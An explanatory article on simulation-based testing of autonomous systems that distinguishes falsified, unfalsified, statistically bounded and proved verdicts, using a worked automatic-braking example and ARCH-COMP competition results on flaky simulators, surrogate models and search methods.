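# Verified and Falsified Verdicts in Simulation-Based Testing of Autonomous Systems

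## What does a simulation campaign test, and which verdicts can it return?

Engineers use simulation-based testing to check autonomous vehicles, aircraft and robots against written requirements before people depend on them. They connect the control software to a computer model of the machine and its surroundings, run the model under many conditions, and compare each run with the requirement. A campaign is a finite set of runs made to judge one requirement, and every campaign ends in a verdict. If any run breaks the requirement, the verdict is "falsified". If none does, engineers often report the system as "verified", which can mean anything from a search that found no violation to a mathematical proof.

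Simulation is used because the alternatives work badly for complex machines. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2021) notes that these systems are often too complex for formal verification, which means proving that a system meets its requirement, and that testing them in the real world during development can be too dangerous. Road testing is also slow, because a system that has reached that stage may fail only very rarely. *On Optimization-Based Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Ramezani, 2022) adds that many industrial systems do not exist in a form that a proof tool can process. For systems that mix continuous physics with discrete software, verification is in general undecidable, meaning that no algorithm gives the correct answer in every case.

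Simulation needs only a model that runs, and it can handle models of any size, which matters when a premium car may contain 100 million lines of code. Kapinski, Deshmukh and colleagues (2016) give that figure in *Simulation-Based Approaches for Verification of Embedded Control Systems*, but they also point out that a simulation only approximates the system's behaviour, and only for the particular conditions that somebody chose to run.

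### The parts of a campaign

An automatic braking system is a small enough example to work through by hand. A car travelling at a speed v between 10 and 25 m/s (36 to 90 km/h) detects a stationary obstacle at a distance d between 70 and 100 m. It waits 0.5 s, then brakes at 6 m/s² until it stops. The requirement is that the car stay at least 2 m from the obstacle for 10 s.

The system under test is the one the verdict will be about, which here is the braking controller and in other campaigns is the complete driving software. Its version has to stay fixed because every update, retraining run or sensor replacement can change how the system behaves, as the defence-research *White paper* (2026) points out, and each one requires new evidence. In *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026), the system under test is a decision-support agent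 working with simulated casualties, landing zones and routes. One experiment replaces the agent's scripted planner with a language model and keeps the rest of the set-up the same, so any change in the results comes from the planner.

The simulator computes what happens next. For the braking car, it needs only the school formulas for constant speed and constant deceleration. Corso and colleagues write the general case as a function, s = f(x). Here x is the sequence of disturbances that the tester chooses, s is the resulting sequence of states, and f combines the system and its environment, neither of which changes during the campaign. The tester usually treats f as a black box, evaluating it at any x without seeing how it works inside.

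The input space is the set of all possible inputs x. An input can include initial conditions, parameters, and signals that vary during a run. For the braking car, the input space is a rectangle, 15 m/s wide and 30 m high. Most input spaces are far larger. One example comes from ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition between tools for testing and verifying such systems. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes its latest round on finding violations. The competition's model of an automatic transmission takes a throttle signal between 0 and 100 and a brake signal between 0 and 325. Both can change over time, so the input space has infinitely many dimensions. Testers reduce the number of dimensions by describing each signal with a few control points. Ramezani warns that testers often choose the number of control points arbitrarily, and that this number can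 determine whether a search finds a violation.

An input space is also usually narrower than the operational design domain, the range of roads, weather and speeds in which the system has to work. The braking rectangle contains no wet roads or moving obstacles, so a verdict on it does not apply to either.

A specification is a requirement precise enough for a program to check. Engineers often write it in signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for statements about real-valued signals over time. Its basic units are inequalities, and operators such as "always" and "eventually" specify when an inequality must hold. The braking requirement becomes □[0,10] (gap ≥ 2), where the box stands for "always" and the brackets give the interval in seconds. Kapinski and colleagues think people underrate the work of writing good specifications. That work matters because the campaign checks the car only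 against the formula, so a car that kept the required gap by braking hard enough to injure its passengers would pass.

Each run leaves a trace, the record over time of positions, speeds and whatever else the simulator logs. A monitor reads the trace and decides whether the specification holds on it. In a simulation the monitor can wait until the run is over and work with the whole signal, whereas a monitor on a moving car has to judge from what it has seen so far. Many monitors return a number along with the yes or no. This is the robustness value, or margin: positive if the specification holds, negative if it fails, with a size that says by how much. For the braking car the margin is the smallest gap minus the required 2 m. The gap is smallest once the car has stopped, after 0.5v metres of travel before braking and v²/12 metres during it, which gives

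margin = d − 0.5v − v²/12 − 2.

The margin shrinks as v increases and grows as d increases, so it is smallest at the corner of the rectangle where v = 25 and d = 70. The margin there is 70 − 12.5 − 52.08 − 2 = 3.42 m.

Most of the difficulty in a simulation campaign is in reaching a verdict about the whole input space from monitor results that each cover only one trace.

### One failure against any number of passes

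Suppose a second version of the car has a software fault. When the speed is between 24.50 and 24.65 m/s and the distance is between 71.0 and 71.3 m, braking starts after 1.5 s instead of 0.5 s. Those ranges cover a hundredth of the speeds and a hundredth of the distances, so the fault affects one ten-thousandth of the input space. The car hits the obstacle at about 14 m/s (50 km/h) inside that region, but just outside it the car stops with a gap over 6 m larger than required.

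A tester wants to establish a claim about every speed and distance in the rectangle. For the faulty car, a single run at v = 24.6 and d = 71.2 disproves that claim, however many other runs succeed. An input that disproves the claim is called a counterexample, and the search for one is called falsification.

Now suppose the tester never tries that patch. A campaign over all whole-number speeds and distances has 16 × 31 = 496 runs. The faulty car passes every one, with the same traces as the correct car and the same worst margin of 3.42 m, so no analysis of the traces could tell the cars apart. A finer grid would catch this particular fault, but any finite list of test points misses some small rectangle, and a car with its fault there would also pass.

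Kapinski and colleagues build this asymmetry into their definitions. Testing means checking whether a property holds for finite sets of parameters and inputs. Verification means proving that it holds for the full sets, which may be infinite, and falsification means searching the full sets for a single violation. However many tests engineers run on a system with continuous inputs, it remains "almost everywhere, untested", because finitely many points in a rectangle have no area. They also observe that verifying a system is logically the same problem as determining whether it can be falsified. An unsuccessful search therefore doesn't verify the system, because a counterexample may still exist.

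Only knowledge from outside the runs can close this gap. If a tester knew that the margin could never change by more than a certain number of metres for each extra metre per second of speed, a run that passed comfortably would show that runs at nearby speeds also pass. The correct car's margin is limited in this way, but the faulty car's margin drops from above 6 m to below −17 m at the edge of the patch, and nothing in the 496 traces indicates this drop.

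### Why specifications carry a time limit

The possible inputs are infinite, and so is the time that a requirement can cover. "The car never comes within 2 m of the obstacle" covers all future time, but a simulation has to stop. In *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026) use a three-valued logic to work out what a finite observation can settle. The verdict on a finite trace is "true" if every possible continuation satisfies the property, "false" if every continuation violates it, and "?" otherwise. For "the bad state is never reached", the verdict stays at "?" until the bad state occurs, and is permanently "false" from then on. Confirming such a property would take the entire infinite sequence, as *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) also notes.

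The reverse is true of "eventually" properties, which a finite trace can confirm but cannot refute. A trace confirms "the vehicle eventually reaches its goal" as soon as the vehicle arrives, but a vehicle still on its way after an hour has not violated the property, because it may still arrive. Corso and colleagues likewise distinguish safety properties (something bad never happens), which a concrete counterexample can refute, from liveness properties (something good eventually happens), which need a formal argument to show a violation.

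A time limit removes both difficulties. With the interval [0,10], a 10 s trace covers the whole period the specification applies to, so the monitor can return a yes or no verdict. One of the sample specifications in the survey by Corso and colleagues requires a vehicle to come within 10 feet of its goal in the next 100 seconds, and a simulation of that length can verify or falsify it. Another requires that two aircraft never come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time, over the interval [0,∞]. A simulation can falsify that specification but cannot verify it, even for a single encounter.

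All the ARCH-COMP falsification requirements have time bounds. The speed in the transmission model must stay below 120 for 20 s, and an F-16 in a ground-avoidance manoeuvre must keep its altitude above zero for 15 s. When one time condition is nested inside another, their lengths add up. Under one transmission requirement, whenever the model shifts into first gear during the first 30 s, a period of at least 2.5 s in that gear must begin within 0.1 s. Checking this requires a trace of up to 32.6 s, and the competition's minimum simulation time for that model is 33 s.

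The time limit makes the question answerable by restricting it to a fixed period. An aircraft still diving a few metres above the ground at 15 s therefore satisfies the F-16 requirement. The 10 s limit causes no problem for the braking car, because the correct car stops within 4.7 s and the obstacle does not move. In general, someone has to argue separately that the danger is over by the time limit, because the simulation does not establish this.

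### Three things that people call "verified"

It is useful to name different kinds of result separately, because writers in the field use terms loosely. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) says that writers often discuss falsification under the heading of "simulation-based verification", although falsification provides no formal proof of correctness. Corso and colleagues count a system as safe if adequate exploration has found no failure, or if the probability of failure is below an acceptable threshold. These are two different findings under one label, and they set formal proof aside as a third kind of finding. The textbook by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, *Algorithms for Validation*, likewise treats falsification, estimating failure probabilities and formal reachability as separate tasks.

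"Unfalsified" means that the budget ran out before the campaign found a counterexample. The verdict describes one search, defined by the system, the input space, the number of runs and the method of choosing them, and changing any of these can reverse it. Khandait and colleagues report results for the requirement that the transmission model's speed stay below 120 for 20 s, with constrained input signals. Uniform random sampling found no violation in ten attempts of up to 1,500 simulations each. GLLMPro, a tool that asks a large language model to propose inputs, found one with its first simulation in all ten of its attempts. The model and the requirement were the same throughout, so the ten unfalsified verdicts reflected the weakness of random sampling on this problem and were not evidence of safety.

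"Statistically bounded" means that the probability of failure lies below a stated value, at a stated confidence, when inputs come from a stated distribution. Corso and colleagues define the failure probability as the expected frequency of violations under a model of how likely each disturbance is, so the number is meaningless without that model. If all speeds and distances in the rectangle are equally likely, the faulty car fails once in 10,000 encounters, and the statement "the failure probability is below one in a thousand" is true even though the car sometimes crashes. If the same car, running the same software, meets only speeds from 24 to 25 m/s and distances from 70 to 75 m, again all equally likely, it fails 9 times in 1,000 and the bound no longer holds.

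Engineers tend to use such bounds where proof is infeasible. The verification scheme in *IDDMBSE* (2026), for instance, uses simulation campaigns to estimate failure rates, with confidence bounds, for parts of a system whose formal models are intractable. In ARCH-COMP, one method, Part-X, bounds the falsification volume, which is the share of the input space made up of counterexamples. For a simulated steam condenser with constrained inputs, it found no violation in ten attempts and put that share at no more than 0.000027, at 95% confidence. Khandait and colleagues consider this kind of information most important when nobody has falsified the requirement.

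"Proved" means that every input in the input space satisfies the specification in a stated mathematical model. The correct braking car has a proof because its margin falls with speed and rises with distance, so the minimum over the whole rectangle is 3.42 m, at the corner with the highest speed and shortest distance. Proofs about learned controllers require much more elaborate methods. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark similar to the braking car. A neural network with five layers of 20 neurons controls a car following another, the car in front slows down suddenly, and the following car must keep a safe distance for the next 5 s. The tools use reachability analysis, which computes a set that encloses every state the system can reach from any permitted starting condition, and check that the whole set is safe, rather than trying starting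 points one at a time.

That benchmark covers a narrow range of conditions. The following car's initial speed varies by only 0.2, from 30 to 30.2, while the braking example allows a range of 15 m/s. Sasaki and colleagues acknowledge that such methods still cannot handle the very large networks in many real applications.

Unlike an unfalsified verdict, a proof covers every input, and it needs no assumption about how often each input occurs. However, it holds only for the model of the system. In *Runtime Verification*, lecture notes on checking systems while they run, Bollig (2026) distinguishes models that accurately reflect the implementation from those that hide or abstract details, and warns that a verdict reached in advance may mislead in the second case. For example, an engineer who models the faulty car's braking with a delay of 0.5 s can prove that the gap never falls below 5.42 m.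 The proof is valid, but the car still hits the obstacle because the equations leave out the fault in its code.

Tools also return "unknown". A monitor does so when the trace is too short to decide the property. *Monitoring Data Minimisation* (2018) classes "true" and "false" as conclusive verdicts and "unknown" as inconclusive. A proof tool returns "unknown" when it runs out of time or memory. It may also have to do so when the set of states it computed overlaps the unsafe region. That set contains all reachable states but also some unreachable ones, so the tool cannot tell whether the system can reach any of the unsafe states in the overlap.

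Undetermined results are common. *Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models* (2025) compiled a baseline from established formal tools, which proved 12 requirements, falsified 17 and left 29 undetermined, mostly because the calculations were too complex. A summary that listed every requirement without a counterexample as "verified" would report 41 verified requirements, although the tools proved only 12.

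## What does a falsified verdict establish?

A falsified verdict comes with evidence that other people can check. Anyone given the input that broke the requirement can rerun it and see whether the requirement fails, without having to trust the search that found the input or know how it worked. For the faulty braking car, the input is a speed of 24.6 m/s and a distance of 71.2 m, and a pocket calculator is enough to check it. With braking delayed by 1.5 s, the car covers 36.9 m before it begins to slow down. It has 34.3 m left, and after braking over that distance at 6 m/s² it is still moving at 13.9 m/s.

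A falsifying run is evidence only against the simulated system, and the verdict can still be wrong or irrelevant. The simulator may behave differently when the same test is repeated, or its physics may contain an error. The monitor may misjudge the trace. The input may lie outside the operational design domain, or the formula may forbid behavior that nobody objects to. Even if the counterexample passes all these checks, a track test is still needed to find out whether the physical car would crash.

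### Failures that do not repeat

Replaying a counterexample only works if the same input produces the same trace, and in some driving simulators it often doesn't. *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin) measures this in CARLA, a widely used open-source simulator. The study ran a driving system, TransFuser++, repeatedly on 220 routes of about 150 m and checked each run against eleven safety requirements. Each route was built around one dangerous event, such as a pedestrian stepping out from between parked cars. A scenario counted as flaky if its result changed between runs even though the scenario and driving software stayed the same. In total, 43.6% of the scenarios were flaky, and one of the requirements most affected was the ban on collisions with other vehicles.

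The same team found only 3 flaky scenarios in 1,000 in MetaDrive, a lighter simulator, but the results aren't directly comparable because the MetaDrive runs used a simpler driving agent on roads without pedestrians. *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023) found that flakiness affected between 4% and 74% of tests, depending on the configuration and the kind of flakiness counted. These figures are as reported in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026), which adds that re-running the tests also changed how many failures the campaign detected.

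CARLA runs on a game engine, which does many calculations in parallel and doesn't guarantee their order. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) found that CARLA runs vary more when the computer is under heavy load and when collisions occur. The second is a problem because collisions are what testers are looking for. *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) notes that CARLA also doesn't record how many pedestrians and vehicles it managed to place in the scene, so a tester who has saved the configuration may not know what was on the road.

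When a test fails on some runs and passes on others, the meaning of the failure depends on the source of the variation. Valle and colleagues tested an industrial lift system whose simulator is deterministic but whose dispatching software uses a randomised search to assign lifts. A passing re-run of that system doesn't invalidate an earlier failure, because the dispatcher can make the same bad decision in a real building. A passing re-run also doesn't invalidate a failure caused by noise that engineers add on purpose, such as a simulated laser sensor that occasionally drops points, and saving the random seed makes such a run repeatable. If the variation comes from the timing of threads inside the simulator, the failure may have no counterpart outside it.

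A single re-run therefore establishes little, whether it passes or fails. If an input fails in 40% of runs, one re-run has a 60% chance of passing. It takes six independent runs to bring the chance of no failure below 5% (0.6⁶ ≈ 0.047), and 29 if the input fails in 10% of runs.

Delta debugging shortens a failing input by repeatedly removing parts and keeping each shorter version that still fails. It may reduce a day of lift traffic with thousands of passengers to the few calls just before the bad decision. Classical delta debugging runs each shorter version only once, which is unreliable in a flaky simulator, so Valle and colleagues used repeated runs and a statistical comparison instead. The shortened inputs often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals, because the removed parts had added random variation.

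### The same road in three simulators

A failure that repeats perfectly can still be a product of one simulator's physics or graphics. In an example from *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025), a lane-keeping system driving a 70 m road with three bends stayed in its lane in the Udacity simulator but left it in Donkey and BeamNG.

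They then measured how common such disagreements are, using three lane-keeping systems of increasing complexity. They called a failure valid if it occurred in all three simulators. On average, 47% of the failures found by searching in one simulator were valid. The share rose to 70% when the search ran every candidate road in two simulators at once and favoured roads on which the two simulators agreed. An older method, which runs a separate search in each of two simulators and then merges the results, reached 65%.

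More than half of the failures from the single-simulator searches thus depended on the choice of simulator. Sorokin and colleagues assume that a failure common to all three simulators is a true defect of the driving system. That is reasonable for deciding what to investigate first, but simulators that share a simplification can all produce the same false failure. Conversely, if only one simulator models a certain effect properly, a real defect may appear only there, and a team that discards every failure not common to all three will miss it.

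### How a competition re-checks its counterexamples

Repeated runs do not reveal a mistake that is the same every time, such as a mistyped formula. ARCH-COMP, the yearly tool competition, has looked for such mistakes since 2021. Each team submits the inputs that its tool reported as violating a requirement. An organiser runs them through a reference copy of the model and checks whether each input stays within the permitted range, whether the trace violates the requirement, and whether the reported margin is consistent with the verdict.

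The first round exposed several errors. Ernst, Arcaini and colleagues (2021), in *ARCH-COMP 2021 Category Report*, traced one false counterexample to a formula copied incorrectly into a tool. A file in the competition's repository gave the maximum brake input as 350 instead of 325. For a fuel-control model whose equations are hard to solve accurately, one tool's results were off by about 0.015 on average, although the limits in the requirements were only 0.007 and 0.008. The checker itself had inherited the wrong time bounds for one requirement and rejected correct results from other tools.

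That year, Ernst and colleagues allowed a tolerance when confirming reported violations, because rounding and differences between software versions made exact agreement unrealistic. For the requirement that a car's speed stay below 120, they accepted a reported violation even if the recomputed margin was positive, as long as it was below 1.2. Some confirmed counterexamples may therefore have narrowly satisfied the requirement.

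*ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) describes three disagreements from the 2025 round that had very different outcomes.

The first concerns FalCAuN, a tool that learns a simplified model of the system and divides time into steps. It reported violations of a requirement on a line of five cars: within 30 s after every moment in the first 65 s, the last two cars must begin a stretch of at least 5 s in which they are at least 8 apart. The re-check did not confirm all of them, because FalCAuN, which used 5 s steps for this model, ignores some of what happens between its time points. Suppose the cars are far enough apart from second 7 to second 12. That stretch is long enough, but the steps from 5 to 10 and from 10 to 15 each include a moment when the cars are too close. No complete step qualifies, so the tool may report a violation that never happened. The effect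 can be large, as in 2021, when the re-check confirmed 12 of the 172 violations FalCAuN reported for three transmission requirements. Ernst and colleagues point out that the unconfirmed runs can still interest an engineer as near misses.

In the second case, the tool and the checker were both right. In the fuel-control model's normal mode, the throttle angle must stay below 61.2 degrees, and the checker rejected some inputs because they contained exactly 61.2. The tool had used values just under the limit, but the results file stored only a limited number of digits, so they were rounded up.

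The third discrepancy is unresolved. It concerns a benchmark in which a neural network keeps a magnet floating at a chosen height. Two tools, ARIsTEO and ATheNA, submitted counterexamples, but according to the checker, several did not violate the requirement. A manual inspection supported the tools' results. The checker's developer had not taken part that year and the organisers had no time to debug it, so the 2025 report counted the tools' results as correct. In the 2026 report, Khandait and colleagues give no confirmed count for these two tools on that benchmark and still list the discrepancies as unfinished work. The manual inspection is some evidence for these verdicts, but it is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent programs.

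Other entries are unexplained. Part-X, which estimates falsification volume, reported violations of two fuel-control requirements in all ten attempts, but the re-check confirmed none of them.

### Correct runs that answer the wrong question

Re-checking a trace against a formula does not establish that the formula is the right one. *ARCH-COMP 2024 Category Report* (Khandait, Formica and colleagues, 2024) corrected the five-car requirement because the printed version differed from the online version, which the teams had been using. The version in the 2021 report required the cars to keep their distance regularly for 20 s at a time, and the corrected version requires only 5 s. A run in which the cars regularly did so for 10 s at a time would violate the 2021 version and satisfy the corrected one.

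A re-check also does not establish that the input matters in practice. The competition's transmission model explicitly permits full throttle and full brake at the same time. An input that uses both is a legitimate counterexample for the benchmark, but a manufacturer should act on it only if the operational design domain includes drivers who press both pedals. Someone has to look at the input to judge that. If the domain does not include such drivers, the right response is to correct the input space and run the campaign again, since a search that stops at its first counterexample may not have reached a failure that matters.

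### Hits on a cheap model

Some models take hours to simulate once, which rules out a search with thousands of runs. A tool can instead search a surrogate, a fast approximation fitted to a few runs of the full simulator. An input that fails on the surrogate is only a candidate, because it may not fail in the full simulator. For example, if a surrogate for the correct braking car underestimates the margin by 4 m, it predicts a violation of 0.58 m at 25 m/s and 70 m, even though the full simulator gives a margin of +3.42 m.

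A tool that searches a surrogate model has to re-run its counterexamples on the original model, and the 2025 ARCH-COMP report describes three tools that do. ARIsTEO uses each false counterexample to refine the surrogate and then searches again. The neural-network version of FlexiFal adds a constraint that excludes the false counterexample. FReaK fits a linear model, computes which states that model can reach, and solves an optimisation problem to find the trajectory with the lowest margin. It then runs the corresponding input on the original system, and the run either breaks the requirement or supplies new data for the next surrogate. Re-running counterexamples also makes sense when somebody translates a model by hand. In 2021 the zlscheck team rewrote all the benchmark models in another programming language, tested the tool's counterexamples on the originals, and discarded those that did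 not break the requirement there.

Re-running removes false alarms, but it doesn't find failures that the surrogate misses. A smooth surrogate fitted to a few dozen runs of the faulty braking car would almost certainly miss the small patch of inputs where braking starts late. Nothing would direct the search there, so the original model would never be run on those inputs.

### One failure is not a failure rate

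A confirmed counterexample proves that at least one failing input exists, but does not show how many others there are. In the ARCH-COMP results for constrained inputs, all ten Part-X attempts falsified the requirement that the transmission model's speed stay below 120, and Part-X estimated at 95% confidence that counterexamples make up at most 0.06% of the input space. All ten attempts also falsified a requirement about third gear, but Part-X estimated the share of counterexamples there at 84% or more. These estimates need some caution, because the printed upper bound for the second-gear requirement is zero even though Part-X found a counterexample every time.

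The volume of a set of inputs doesn't measure how often a car will meet them, because some inputs are far more common than others. One answer is to search for the most likely failure, which Corso and colleagues distinguish from ordinary falsification in their survey. This search requires a probability model p(x) for the disturbances, and looks for the input x with the highest p(x) among those that violate the specification. When the disturbances at successive moments are independent, log p(x) is the sum of their log probabilities, so the search can add a penalty for each unlikely disturbance as the run proceeds.

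In the braking example without the software fault, the car approaches at 25 m/s and detects the obstacle at 70 m, where its margin is 3.42 m. Suppose its deceleration and delay now vary independently, following normal distributions with means of 6 m/s² and 0.5 s and standard deviations of 0.1 m/s² and 0.02 s. An ordinary search might return a failure with average deceleration and a delay of 0.64 s. This breaks the requirement by 8 cm, but the delay is seven standard deviations above the mean. The most likely failure combines a deceleration of about 5.7 m/s² with a delay of about 0.53 s, roughly 3 and 1.5 standard deviations from their means. Its probability density is more than 100 million times that of the first failure, and it directs the engineer's attention to slightly weak brakes rather than a delay that will practically never occur.

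To get a failure rate, the engineer still has to add up the probabilities of all the failing combinations, which here come to about one approach in 2,000 at that speed and distance. A system with many moderately unlikely failures can be more dangerous than one with a single, more likely failure. The ranking also depends entirely on p(x), so an engineer who has underestimated how much the delay varies will identify the wrong failure as the most likely.

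### After a repair

After engineers change the software, the natural first test is to replay the counterexample. If the test still fails, the repair has not worked, but if it passes, they know only that the changed software works on that one input.

Suppose the faulty braking car fails at speeds from 24.50 to 24.65 m/s and distances from 71.0 to 71.3 m. Its programmers receive the counterexample at 24.6 m/s and 71.2 m and correct the delay only for speeds from 24.55 to 24.65 m/s and distances from 71.1 to 71.3 m. The car now passes the test at that point, but more than half of the failing region remains. At 24.52 m/s and 71.05 m, for example, the car still hits the obstacle. If all inputs are equally likely, the failure probability has fallen only from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 18,000.

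The engineers are much more likely to find what remains of the fault if they test near the old counterexample. Twenty random runs over the whole input space have about a 0.1% chance of hitting the remaining fault, while twenty within 0.1 m/s and 0.2 m of the old counterexample have a chance of more than 99.9%, because the fault takes up 31% of that small region. The old counterexample is therefore more useful as a guide to where to search than as a test to pass. But nearby runs won't reveal whether the same programming error also causes failures in a distant part of the input space, so somebody still has to find the cause in the code.

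The passes from the earlier campaign also belong to the old version, so they no longer count for the repaired car. In a flaky simulator, a single clean replay of the counterexample is weak evidence that the repair worked. If the car failed in 40% of the replays before the repair, it would pass a single replay 60% of the time even if the repair had done nothing.

### A procedure for confirming a counterexample

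1. Save the input at full precision, together with the software version, the simulator version and its settings, the random seed and the whole trace.
2. If the hit came from a surrogate or a translated model, run it on the original.
3. Repeat the run, and report the fraction that fail. If the results vary, find out whether the system under test or the simulator causes the variation.
4. Check the input against the permitted ranges and against the operational design domain.
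5. Judge the trace with a second, independently written monitor, and sample the signals more finely if the formula depends on short intervals.
6. Run the input again with a smaller time step and, if possible, in a second simulator. Investigate a disagreement before discarding the failure.
7. Have someone who knows the purpose of the requirement look at the trace and decide whether it shows the behaviour that the requirement was supposed to rule out.
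8. After a repair, replay the counterexample as many times as its earlier failure rate calls for, search its neighbourhood, and then repeat the full campaign on the new version.

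## What does it show when a search finds no violation?

A search that finds no violation shows only that the system passed on the inputs it tried, and how informative this is depends on how the search chose them. Waga (2020), in *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Robustness-Guided Black-Box Checking*, says one of the field's big problems is that a failed search yields very little information. The ARCH-COMP results illustrate this problem.

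### One pass through the loop

Most tools repeat the same cycle until they find a violation or run out of budget. Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026) work through this cycle in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, using AT1, the ARCH-COMP requirement that the transmission model's speed stay below 120 for 20 s.

A candidate input is a list of ten numbers, seven control points for the throttle and three for the brake. Each signal's control points are evenly spaced over 50 s, and interpolation fills in the values between them. The simulator runs the car with that input, and a monitor computes the margin, which for AT1 is 120 minus the highest speed in the first 20 s. If the margin is negative, the search stops with a counterexample. Otherwise, an optimiser uses the margins computed so far to propose another ten numbers.

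Two of their inputs differ only in the later throttle values, and neither uses the brake. With full throttle at the first three points and none afterwards, the car peaks at 119.6 within the 20 s, a margin of about 0.4. With full throttle at all seven points, it reaches 120.2, a margin of about −0.2. The third throttle point is at 16.7 s and the fourth is at 25 s, so in the first input the throttle starts closing about three seconds before the 20 s end.

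The reduction to ten numbers also limits what the search can find. The three brake points are 25 s apart, so no candidate includes a one-second tap on the brake. If such a tap caused a violation, the search would miss it however long it ran.

### How the search chooses the next input

Uniform random sampling draws each input independently, without using the margins. Simulated annealing takes random steps from its current input, keeps any step that lowers the margin, and sometimes accepts one that raises it to escape a local minimum. Evolutionary methods keep a population of inputs and produce the next generation by mixing and perturbing those with the lowest margins.

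Bayesian optimisation uses more computation to choose each input so that it needs fewer simulations. It fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that reproduces the margins measured so far and predicts a margin, with a standard deviation, for every untested input. It often picks the input with the largest expected improvement, which is the average amount by which a run there would reduce the lowest margin found so far. Suppose the lowest margin found for a braking car is 5 m. One untested input has a predicted margin of 5.5 m with a standard deviation of 0.1 m, and another has 7 m with a standard deviation of 2 m. The expected improvement is practically zero for the first and 0.17 m for the second, so the method tests the second, even though its predicted margin is higher.

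ForeSee, one of the ARCH-COMP tools, runs a tree search over the structure of the formula. It selects a part of the requirement to try to violate and runs an evolutionary optimiser on that part, which also avoids comparing signals measured on different scales. Other tree-search tools extend a simulation a few seconds at a time and branch from the most promising partial runs. Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues (2026), in *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments*, point out that the second approach suits requirements that a system breaks at a definite moment, such as a ban on collisions, but not those it breaks by never reaching its goal.

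Surrogate methods differ in the kind of approximation they search. FlexiFal, the tool that Kundu, Gon and Ray (2025) describe in *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, can use a decision tree that predicts the margin from the input. FalCAuN, Waga's tool, learns a finite-state machine from the runs and checks it exhaustively. If the machine satisfies the requirement and further tests find no difference between the machine and the system, FalCAuN reports that the system satisfies the requirement. Waga warns that this answer "is not always correct". To guarantee that it is correct, a tester needs outside knowledge, such as an upper limit on the number of states in the real system.

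Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues replaced the optimiser with a language model. Its prompt contains the names of the inputs and outputs, the earlier inputs with their margins, and the output values at the moment that determined each margin. Their tool needed fewer runs on average than the established tools on 14 of 21 ARCH-COMP requirements. On six requirements, it typically found a violation with its first input, before any margins were available. Names such as "throttle" and "speed" evidently provide useful information about cars. They would not help find the late-braking fault from the earlier example, because nothing about the names points to a speed of 24.6 m/s and a distance of 71.2 m.

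### Convergence without a deadline

Some of these methods are guaranteed to converge to the lowest margin as the number of runs grows without limit. Even uniform random sampling is certain to find a violation eventually if the failing inputs make up a positive share of the input space.

The guarantee does not specify how many runs are needed. The faulty braking car fails on one input in 10,000, so a random campaign of 1,500 runs has a 14% chance of exposing the fault, and reaching a 95% chance takes about 30,000 runs. If the faulty patch were a hundred times smaller, reaching a 95% chance would take 3 million. Waga notes that simulators for self-driving cars typically run at about real time. At 10 s per run, 30,000 runs would take one machine three and a half days, and 3 million would take almost a year. The guarantee holds in both cases, but a tester who does not know the size of the patch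 cannot tell how many runs would be enough.

Using the margin to guide the search does not remove this problem and can hide it. For the faulty car, the margin falls steadily towards the corner of the input space with the highest speed and the shortest distance. An optimiser soon reaches that corner, finds a margin of 3.42 m, and spends the rest of its budget nearby. Unless one of its steps happens to land in the patch, the lowest margin stops falling and the search looks finished, just as it would for the correct car. Independent random runs at least support a bound on the failure probability, but that calculation does not apply when an optimiser chooses runs based on earlier ones.

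In *Part-X*, Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues (2021) call falsification a family of best-effort methods. They consider the lack of a guarantee with a finite budget a major limitation that prevents the use of these methods in certification.

### The same models, different searches

In the 2025 round of ARCH-COMP, each tool had ten trials per requirement, with a nominal limit of 1,500 runs per trial. The competition poses most problems in two versions, one with free inputs, where each team decides how to describe the signals, and one with constrained inputs, where the organisers fix the format. The table gives the free-input results for AT1 and for CC4, which requires the last two of five cars to regularly keep at least 8 apart for 5 s.

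| Tool | Search method | AT1: trials with a reported violation (mean runs) | CC4: trials with a reported violation (mean runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random | No guidance | 0 | 0 |
| ARIsTEO | Surrogate model | 0 | 0 |
| ConBO-LS | Bayesian optimisation | 0 | 0 |
| ATheNA | Simulated annealing with hand-written hints | 0 | 1 (561) |
| ForeSee | Tree search with an evolutionary optimiser | 5 (406) | 7 (477), not validated |
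| FalCAuN | Learned finite-state machine | 10 (448) | 5 (666), not all confirmed |
| FReaK | Linear surrogate model | 10 (4.8) | 10 (177) |

Uniform random sampling found no violation on AT1 in 15,000 runs, while FReaK needed about five runs per trial to find one. Random sampling may have failed because the known counterexample uses full throttle and no brake, an extreme of the input space where random draws seldom fall. If a violation needed three throttle values in the top 5% of their range and two brake values in the bottom 5%, a random input would qualify about once in 3 million draws. FalCAuN tries only three throttle settings (0, 50 and 100) and two brake settings, so full throttle with no brake is one of its few options.

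ATheNA's failure on AT1 is more surprising, because its team had reverse-engineered the model. They added a hand-written score that rewards high throttle in the first 17 s and low brake pressure. This was the right idea, but the tool still found no violation in ten trials. The way ConBO-LS divides its runs partly explains its failure. According to Khandait and colleagues, it spreads its 1,500 runs over all of a model's requirements, and the transmission model has ten.

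The gap between tools was even wider on a simulated steam condenser, whose pressure must stay between 87 and 87.5 from second 30 to second 35. With free inputs, FReaK found a violation in every trial, after 45 runs on average, and no other tool found one in any trial. A team using only one of the other tools would have seen ten trials without a violation, even though the model can violate the requirement.

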